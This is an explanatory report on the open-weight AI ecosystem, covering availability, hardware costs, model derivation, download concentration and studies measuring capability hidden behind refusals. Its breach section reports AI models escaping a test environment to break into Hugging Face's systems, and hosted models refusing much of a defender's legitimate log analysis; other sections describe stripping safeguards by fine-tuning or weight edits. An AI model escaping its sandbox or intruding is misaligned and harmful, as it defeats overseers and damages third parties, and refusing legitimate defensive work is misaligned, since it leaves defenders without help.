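# Availability, capability, speed and accountability in the open-weight AI ecosystem

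## How open-weight models are made, shared and used

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. They can then run the model on their own machines, change how it behaves and pass copies on. Most users know AI through hosted models, which stay on the provider's servers and are used through a website, an app or a programming interface. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, which trail the best hosted ones by some months. One of them, Moonshot AI, released the weights of its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

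Critics argue that releasing open weights puts availability and capability ahead of safety and accountability. They say developers rush to release increasingly capable models to anyone who wants them, even though no one can recall a copy that proves dangerous and the rules on who is responsible for it lag behind. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a version of this argument, saying that open-weight models "come with no undo button", but it favors tiered release over ending release altogether. Defenders reply that open weights allow more people to use and scrutinize AI and prevent a few companies from making all the decisions about it.

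Four terms are central to the dispute. Availability is how easily a person can obtain, run, change and keep a model. Capability is what a model can do, including what a skilled user could get it to do with further training. Speed of diffusion is how soon each group of people can use a capability after it first exists. Accountability means that someone identifiable must answer for a model's effects, and others can make them correct those effects.

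### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a very long calculation. Software cuts the user's text into short pieces, called tokens, turns them into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers with the model's weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are random before training. During training, the developer's software runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the developer saves the weights to files. These files determine how the model behaves, but they do not include the training text or the training program.

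Later rounds of training teach the model to answer questions, and usually to refuse some of them. These refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop harmful use. Other safeguards are separate programs, such as filters that check users' requests and the model's answers.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, lists seven degrees of openness in AI models. The most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, are unavailable to outsiders. Among hosted models, some can be used only through an app (Midjourney v7), some can be called by outside programs (Claude 4), and some can also be fine-tuned remotely by customers (GPT-5), which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open. A few developers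 also publish the training data and code, either with restrictions on use, as with the BLOOM model, or with none.

Only a release of that last, unrestricted kind is fully open source. The difference matters in practice because someone with only the weights can use and alter a model but, as Özcan and colleagues point out, cannot rebuild it from scratch. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a typical case. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *Kimi K2.5* (2026), found that the weights are public, the code repository contains no training code, and the training data is not listed. Moonshot's documentation for K2.5 uses the phrase "open-source", but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company consistently wrote "open weight" about the later Kimi K3.

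### The path of one model, Kimi K2.5

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and outsiders have documented much of what happened to it afterwards. Moonshot built it by training an earlier model of its own, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, according to the model card (the documentation that accompanies a published model), which Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF* reproduces. The resulting model has about a trillion weights, most of them in 384 sub-networks, or "experts". For each token, it uses eight chosen experts and one shared one, so only 32 billion weights are active at a time. Until release, Moonshot controls the training data, the refusals, the testing, and whether to publish the model at all.

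It chose to publish on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where people publish and download model files. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) gathered 760,460 models from the hub. By July 2026 the hub held 2.9 million, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry. Its listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* showed 5.35 million downloads in the spring of 2026. One automated system may download the same files many times, so this figure is not a count of people.

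At the hub, Moonshot still writes the model card and picks the licence, but decides little else. K2.5 carries a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive text common in software. Moonshot first used such a version for Kimi K2 in July 2025. The one paragraph it added, quoted by Willison, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". K3's terms are stricter. A business that sells access to models, and that together with its affiliates takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. It is doubtful how much such terms bind anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes them as hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

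People whom Moonshot may never have heard of then download the files from the hub, and many of them make derivatives. A derivative is a model made from another by further training, merging, compression or a similar change, and each such change between the original and a later model is a derivation step. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, not if it merely shares its architecture or code. That test would also exclude distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one's outputs, because this copies behaviour but not weights.

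The best-known derivative of K2.5 is Composer 2, from the coding-software company Cursor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the team compared several base models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and chose K2.5. The team then trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code. It used most of the computing power for this phase on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then moved on to passages of up to 256,000, and finished with a short round of training on specific coding tasks. The next phase was reinforcement learning, in which the model made several attempts at each programming problem in a replica of the Cursor app. Software scored the attempts, and the training adjusted the model's weights to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely.

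Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, compared with the 50.8 Moonshot had reported for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Composer 2 scored 73.7 and K2.5 scored 73.0. The two companies ran the tests with different surrounding software, so the comparison is rough.

Moonshot played a small part in this. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users had spotted traces of it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced that March, and added that Cursor used K2.5 through another company's platform, Fireworks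 AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot could therefore rely on a business agreement, which it does not have with someone who only downloads the files. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 weights.

Other people make the model smaller without trying to change what it knows. Quantisation stores weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes. The files that Moonshot published take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight. Unsloth, a company that specialises in such conversions, offers versions of K2.5 from 16 bits down to one. The small ones still need at least 240 gigabytes of memory, and Unsloth's versions cannot yet handle images, although the original can.

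Quantisation can reduce quality only slightly. *Kimi-K2.5-NVFP4* (2026) reports that a roughly 4-bit version made by the chipmaker AMD scored 92.87% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 93.56% before quantisation. Within months, Hugging Face's family tree for K2.5 grew from 15 quantised versions to 38. Their use is very uneven, with Unsloth's page showing 39,826 downloads in a month and AMD's showing two.

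Merging takes even less computation, because it can work without any training. In one form, each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the matching weights in its two parent models, *w* = *a*·*w*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*w*₂, with *a* between 0 and 1. Another form stacks layers from one model on layers from the other. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) used Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For each, it merged two downloaded versions, one from before and one from after the training that turns the model into an assistant, using a free tool called MergeKit. The procedure did not require Meta's or Alibaba's involvement.

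A model's original developer may not find out that others have built on it. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model from which theirs was derived, but it neither requires this nor verifies the entry. *modelDNA* cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, although some of those presumably have no parent.

A model's weights must be loaded by a program before the model can run. For K2.5, Moonshot AI recommends vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. The hub page for its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives one command to install vLLM and another to start serving the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places to run a model, according to who can see the use: the user's own hardware, a general cloud service, or a company that specialises in hosting models and so knows which ones it is running. When the K3 weights came out in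 July 2026, the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot publishes a tool for checking that someone else's installation of K2.5 works correctly, but whoever runs the installation decides whether to use it.

The last link in the chain is an application. Cursor gives Composer 2 instructions and tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web, and its customers see a coding assistant. Cursor, rather than Moonshot two companies away, decides what the assistant may access or change and how it should behave.

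### What a provider can do after launch, and what ends on download

A provider keeps four powers over a hosted model after launch. When someone downloads a model, the provider loses all four over that copy, though some weaker substitutes remain.

| Power | Over a hosted model | Over a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider can log requests and answers and look for misuse. | Ends. By default the developer sees nothing, though a company that hosts the copy may agree to watch for misuse. |
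| Patch | The provider can correct the model or its filters for all users at once. | Ends. The developer can publish a better version, but each holder chooses whether to switch. |
| Limit | The provider can cap use, block kinds of request or turn customers away. | Ends. Only the terms of the licence remain. |
| Cut off | The provider can close an account or retire the model. | Ends. A hub can take down its page, but existing copies still work. |

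Moonshot also runs its models as hosted services, and in 2026 it used two of these powers there for ordinary business reasons. In July, days after launching K3, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). The pause could keep new users away from the model only until the weights became public a week later. In August the company announced that it would retire K2.5 from service at the end of the month, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面Kimi K2.5本月底退役，2.8万亿参数K3已全面接棒* (2026). That decision could not affect the copies people had been downloading since the winter.

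Filters run on the provider's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere must supply new filters or do without. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which Bengio and colleagues judge much easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one. Hosting a model doesn't give the provider complete control either. Users sometimes get around its safeguards with prompts, and a thief could in principle steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

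A business that runs a copy of a model for customers can log what they do with it, and can correct, ration or withdraw it. Cursor, for example, has these four powers over Composer 2. When someone runs a copy on their own machine, nobody else has any of these powers.

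## Availability: who can obtain, run and keep a model

A model can be "available" in three senses: the developer has published the files, a given person can run the model, and nobody can later take away that person's access. Downloading the weights does little for a person without a suitable computer. A hosted chatbot is available only in the second sense, though almost anyone with a phone can use it.

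Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish obtaining a model from running it in *Beyond Release*. They use "release" for the decision to make part of an AI system available to outsiders, and "access" for whatever those outsiders need in order to use it. They sort these needs into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing means computers and money. Technical usability depends on people's skill and on interfaces that let them use the system without it. Utility is how much someone can do with what they have obtained. Sparse documentation lowers utility, for example, because it gives researchers less to work with.

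An open-weight model can be harder to use than a closed one, and even one that is easy to download can be of limited use for some purposes. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models whose developers had made the training data available accounted for 79% of downloads of the most popular models on Hugging Face in 2022, but less than 40% by 2025. This decline matters little to someone who only wants answers from a model, but a great deal to a researcher trying to trace an answer back to the training data.

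### A model for a data centre and a model for a laptop

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further, has 2.8 trillion weights. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, the same as K3's, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). That much storage is cheap, but providing enough memory is difficult. To run the model at a useful speed, its holder must load all the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones.

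Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. That gives a rough rule:

memory in gigabytes ≈ 1.2 × billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

K3.1 Pro needs roughly 1,900 gigabytes of memory at about 4.5 bits per weight. One NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes, so 14 would just about hold the model. In *Kimi-K3*, its documentation page for the earlier model, NVIDIA uses 32 H200s for a single copy, which leaves room for very long texts. At $32,000 each, the price that Solaiman and colleagues used in early 2025, 32 H200s cost just over $1 million, before servers, electricity and staff. DeepSeek v3, one of the two strongest open-weight models in their comparison, needed eight H200s.

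Newer chips have more memory, so K3 can run on one server instead of several. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight NVIDIA B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest way to run it. Such a server is still a data-centre machine. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, points out that a model people can download may still be far too large for them to run locally, and almost rules out running K3.1 Pro on a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

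People who cannot buy such hardware can rent it. GMI Cloud rents out an H200 GPU for $2.60 an hour, so 32 would cost about $83 an hour, or $2,000 a day. Most users would do better to pay by the token for a hosted model. In *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered hosted access in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Leaving input aside, someone renting 32 H200s would have to generate more than 8 million output tokens every hour to beat Moonshot's price.

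Small models can run on consumer hardware. By the same rule, a model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits needs about 5 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. Solaiman and colleagues give an example of that size, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer. Google's more recent Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion weights and needs about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. GMI Cloud lists it among the models that fit on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Once the files are on the disk, a user can run such a model without an account or an internet connection.

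The two models also differ in how secure a user's access is. The owner of the laptop depends on nobody, but someone who uses K3.1 Pro on rented GPUs or through a hosting company can lose access if the provider withdraws the service or raises its prices. For most people, the largest open-weight models are therefore available in much the same way as hosted ones. The main difference is that several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so a user turned away by one can try another.

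### What people download and run

Nobody has a full count of the people who run open-weight models on their own machines. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a partial count, which its security researchers made with the internet-scanning company Censys. They looked for Ollama, a free program for running language models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but its user can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, the researchers scanned the internet for computers opened this way and recorded which models each one offered. They made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 such computers, or hosts, in 130 countries.

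Most of these hosts were visible only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. The figure of 175,108 is a total over most of a year, and far fewer hosts were reachable on any given day. It may also count some machines more than once, because home internet addresses often change.

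Although the hosts were widely scattered, they offered much the same models. Meta's Llama ranked first, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS ranked the families by observations, hosts or days online. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of hosts. Of the formats the researchers observed, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. SentinelLABS's explanation is that people choose models that fit into the memory they have. This is plausible and agrees with the arithmetic above, but the versions that Ollama offers first may also have influenced the choice.

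The scan has two large gaps. It covered only Ollama, so it missed everyone who runs models with vLLM or another alternative, including most of the companies that serve very large models. It also covered only hosts that someone had opened to the internet, deliberately or by mistake, so it missed anyone who kept Ollama's default setting. The true number of people running models locally is probably much higher than 175,108, but the scan can't be used to estimate how much higher. The shares it found for model families and formats also may not hold for the users it missed.

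Download records cover more people but contain less information about what those people do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which record 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. The logs count at most one download per user, per model, per day, which removes many repeated requests from automated systems. For its main results, the study also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software often keeps fetching models that nobody uses any more.

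The researchers wanted to know how far downloads depended on a few suppliers. One of their measures was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the suppliers' shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The concentration index would be 1 if a single supplier had every download, and 0.1 if ten suppliers had equal shares. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists published adaptations of it, and the index fell steeply. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

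A second group of suppliers converts these developers' models into more convenient formats. Three organisations that mainly do this accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. They train no large models of their own, but they strongly influence which models a person with an ordinary computer can run.

Hugging Face (2026) reports more extreme concentration in a review of its hub, with the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, receiving 49.6% of all downloads. This is probably a misreading of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which gives the same percentage for the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most popular in at least one week. Those models were about 0.15% of the hub's total at the time, so downloads were still very concentrated.

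Other results also depend on the counting method. The study attributes 17.1% of recent downloads to Chinese organisations and 15.8% to American ones, while Hugging Face attributes 41% of downloads over the past year to Chinese models. The two sources cover different periods, and they may differ in whether they credit the company or the volunteer when a volunteer repackages a Chinese company's model. Both find that China has overtaken the United States in downloads.

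The download records and the scan agree best on size. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, so a fairly small number of very large models pulled the average up. Many of the small models do jobs other than chat. Among the most popular models, about a third of downloads were for models that turn text into numbers, which other software uses for searching and sorting. Hugging Face warns against making too much of small models' popularity, because developers publish so many more of them. It cites a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size class, in which the typical model with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the typical one with more than 100 billion.

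### Why nobody can take a published model back

Existing copies of a model still work after it is deleted from a hub, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name or to another site. By the time a developer discovers a dangerous flaw, other people will often have published smaller versions in other formats, each on its own page. Removing the model completely would require everyone with a copy to cooperate.

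Such copying is common even among models that a hub might have reason to remove. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Copies in use are also hard to shut down. SentinelLABS found that the hosts in its scan belonged to 4,032 separate networks, some in homes and some with no identifiable owner, and concluded that no central action could switch them all off.

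Irreversibility matters less for the largest models. Anyone can keep the files of K3.1 Pro on a hard drive, but running the model requires a data-centre server, and comparatively few companies own these or rent them out. If all these companies refused to run a certain model, most people could no longer use it, although the files would still exist. They could not restrict a model that fits on a laptop in this way. Better and cheaper hardware makes large models easier to run without these companies, and a developer cannot reverse a release when that happens.

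Most users lose interest in a model long before anyone might want to withdraw it. According to research cited by Hugging Face, active engagement with an open model lasts an average of about six weeks after release. This limits how many people would be affected by a flaw discovered late, but not what a determined person can do with an old copy.

### What users gain from having their own copy

The same permanence benefits people who depend on a model. Solaiman and colleagues note that someone who hosts a model locally can always use the same version, while a hosting provider may change its model without notice. A hospital or laboratory that has tested one version thoroughly may have good reason to keep it.

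Local models also have a privacy advantage, because confidential documents need never leave the building. But the SentinelLABS scan suggests that this depends on competent installation. More than 48% of the hosts it found reported that their models could use outside tools, such as programs or file systems, and many of the hosts required no password. A stranger could get answers about internal documents from a model on a badly configured host. A good hosted service may protect data better than a careless owner does, although its customers have to trust the provider.

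Open weights can also be cheaper, depending heavily on the model and how much it is used. Solaiman and colleagues say that local users face higher costs at the start but can have lower costs in the long term. For a small model on a computer the user already owns, the extra cost is mostly electricity. For K3.1 Pro, a hosted service is cheaper by the sums above unless the machines are almost always busy. Publishing the weights does not guarantee a low hosted price either. Huxiu calculates that K3.1 Pro costs 16 times as much as recent "Flash" models from other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, assuming equal amounts of input and output and DeepSeek's off-peak price.

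Defenders of open weights particularly emphasize languages and countries that the big providers neglect. With the weights, a university or government can fine-tune a model on local texts and run it on domestic hardware, under its own laws. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computation than training a model from scratch, but it can still require a lot of memory for a large model. Solaiman and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes. Methods that adjust only a small set of weights need less memory but sometimes reduce quality.

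There is some evidence that people want such models. Hugging Face finds that models tend to be used most in the regions where they were developed, and that developers often choose the ones that best represent their languages. South Korea named five companies in 2025 to build competitive national models, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face's hub at once in February 2026. But Korean has tens of millions of speakers and the support of a large technology industry, so the success of Korean models is weak evidence that models would succeed in a language with neither. Hugging Face does not report how well adapted models work in small languages, and it has an interest in the answer because it owns the largest hub.

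### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed a model that it could run without anyone's permission. An AI agent had broken into some of its systems between 9 and 13 July, and its security team had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agent had done. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, later summarised what followed in the title of its commentary, *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*.

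According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent its log of the attack to leading hosted models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The team says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left its systems.

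In a later article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) draws on Hugging Face's longer technical account to report that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". The refusals were therefore extensive but not total. Hugging Face did not compare GLM-5.2 with the hosted models without their safeguards, so the case is evidence that the open-weight model was usable, but not that it was better.

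On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, whose weights are private, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI itself had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and they broke out of the test environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. The breach is therefore not evidence about the misuse of open weights, but it shows that keeping a model's weights private does not by itself prevent the model from causing harm.

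Defenders of open weights can fairly cite this case as an example of all three kinds of availability. Z.ai had published the files, Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run them, and no provider could cut the team off during the investigation. Hugging Face draws a narrower conclusion than some of its supporters. It advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

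Hosted providers could solve part of the problem by checking who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders wider use of its models, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the breach. OpenMined argues that Hugging Face lacked a way to prove that the logs came from its own systems and that its security team was authorised to study them. OpenMined is promoting technology for this purpose, but its diagnosis fits the facts. A defender with such approval might not have needed to switch models, but the logs and credentials would still have gone to an outside company, which a local model avoids.

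Few attack victims are as well equipped as Hugging Face. GMI Cloud lists GLM-5.1, the version before the one Hugging Face used, among models that need eight data-centre GPUs. A small company could rent the GPUs, but its logs would then be on someone else's hardware. It could instead run a smaller model on its own machine, if that model were good enough for the job.

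## Capability: what a release adds to what people can already do

A published model's test scores are a poor measure of how much its release adds to what people can already do. The model may refuse tasks that it could do after a little more training, and another model on the same hub may already do the tasks it does accept.

Released capability is what a model does for an ordinary user who leaves its safeguards in place. Extractable capability is the most that a skilled user could get out of the model by removing its refusals, training it further and giving it tools. Added capability is how far this exceeds what the same user could get from the best substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability, such as a rival's release or a stolen copy:

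added capability = extractable capability of the new model − extractable capability of the best substitute

A model's released, extractable and added capability can differ widely. Suppose a new open-weight model is tested on 100 tasks that would help someone break into computer networks. It completes 4 and refuses nearly all the others. After a skilled team retrains it to stop refusing, it completes 70. The best older open-weight model, retrained the same way, completes 68. The new model's released capability is 4, its extractable capability is 70, and its added capability over the older one is 2.

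The older and newer models have to be tested under the same conditions. Suppose that, without safeguards, the new model completes 70 tasks and the older one completes 68, but the older one completes only 5 with its safeguards in place. Comparing 70 with 5 would make the added capability look like 65 tasks, when it is actually 2. Even a difference of 2 could matter, though, if one of those tasks was the step that had been holding attackers back.

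### Why refusals count for less once the weights are public

A hosted model can reasonably be judged with its provider's filters and monitoring in place, but a downloaded copy has neither. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

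Few people have the skill or hardware to retrain a very large model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a hosted one.

A hosted model should get the gentler test only if its safeguards work. Remote fine-tuning has sometimes let customers override a hosted model's refusals, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safe.

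Some open-weight models seldom refuse harmful requests, even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, of GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used after its breach. On hacking and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed two leading hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months. It refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, and a score would have reflected its refusals more than its skill.

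### Measuring the gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI tried to measure how much dangerous capability a model's refusals conceal. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. In this report's terms, this is roughly extractable capability minus released capability.

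They studied two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards in two ways, by brief further training and by a direct edit to the weights that needs no training. Before and after, they measured two things. One was knowledge, which they tested with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. These questions are harmless in themselves but cover related ground. The other was compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answered instead of refusing. They then multiplied the two:

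effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

On the biology questions, accuracy rose with size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95%. If the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, a model with 85% accuracy would score about 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%.

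The trend with size matters most for anyone deciding whether to publish a model. Nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05 with safeguards in place, whatever their size, but the score rose steadily with size once the safeguards were removed. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger from one size to the next. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

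Models whose safeguards were removed by further training usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions. The direct edit caused almost no such drop, so an attacker can remove a model's safeguards without making it much less competent.

The score is crude. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that guessed every answer but always complied would still score 0.25. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous tasks as at the harmless questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the score could overstate the danger if it isn't. The study covers only two model families, both with fairly ordinary safeguards, which is a narrow basis for a general rule about size. It also doesn't measure added capability, because it compares each model only with an altered version of itself.

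### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure both extractable and added capability before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger version, which has about 120 billion weights, to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

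*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for answering requests it had refused. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

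For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.

The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On a test with long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The altered model beat the human expert baseline on that test but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

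With a browser and extra training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, so its release may have added something. Without them, an open rival already matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The hacking version never reached o3's level. Its gain on professional-level challenges was smaller than the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. The gain was small partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most of the remaining failures were general ones, such as wasting time or giving up too early on a promising approach.

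The study's weaknesses bias its results in both directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which makes the capability added by gpt-oss look larger than it was. But it used little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have extracted more than OpenAI did. It also used o3 without refusals to stand in for a hosted model that an attacker had tricked. This assumes the attacker could defeat all of the hosted model's safeguards, which makes the release appear to add less. Some of the differences were smaller than the noise in the tests.

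Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI compared its model with "a moving target", by its own standards and without outside oversight. This describes the decision fairly, although SecureBio took part in the testing. Few other developers published evaluations as thorough as OpenAI's. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

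The results are also specific to August 2025. OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. An open-weight developer with the same test results could not rely on such safeguards. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

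### The case for judging releases by marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The reasoning is that withholding a model prevents little harm if everyone already has access to the same dangerous capability. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate the risks of openness.

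Kapoor and colleagues set out the idea in six steps in 2024. They start with a particular misuse, because a general claim about "cybersecurity" groups together threats for which the answers are quite different. The table shows their argument for two misuses.

| Step | Finding exploitable flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws automatically. | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know. |
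| Establish the existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools. | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already exist. |
| Establish the existing defences | Organisations use several layers of protection and search for flaws themselves. | Platforms can take images down, but the software has spread widely. |
| Look for evidence of what open models add | The researchers knew of no successful malicious use. | Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it. |
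| Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models. | Nobody can stop the models from spreading, but platforms can act against specially adapted versions. |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them. | Misuse of existing models will continue even if future ones are safer. |

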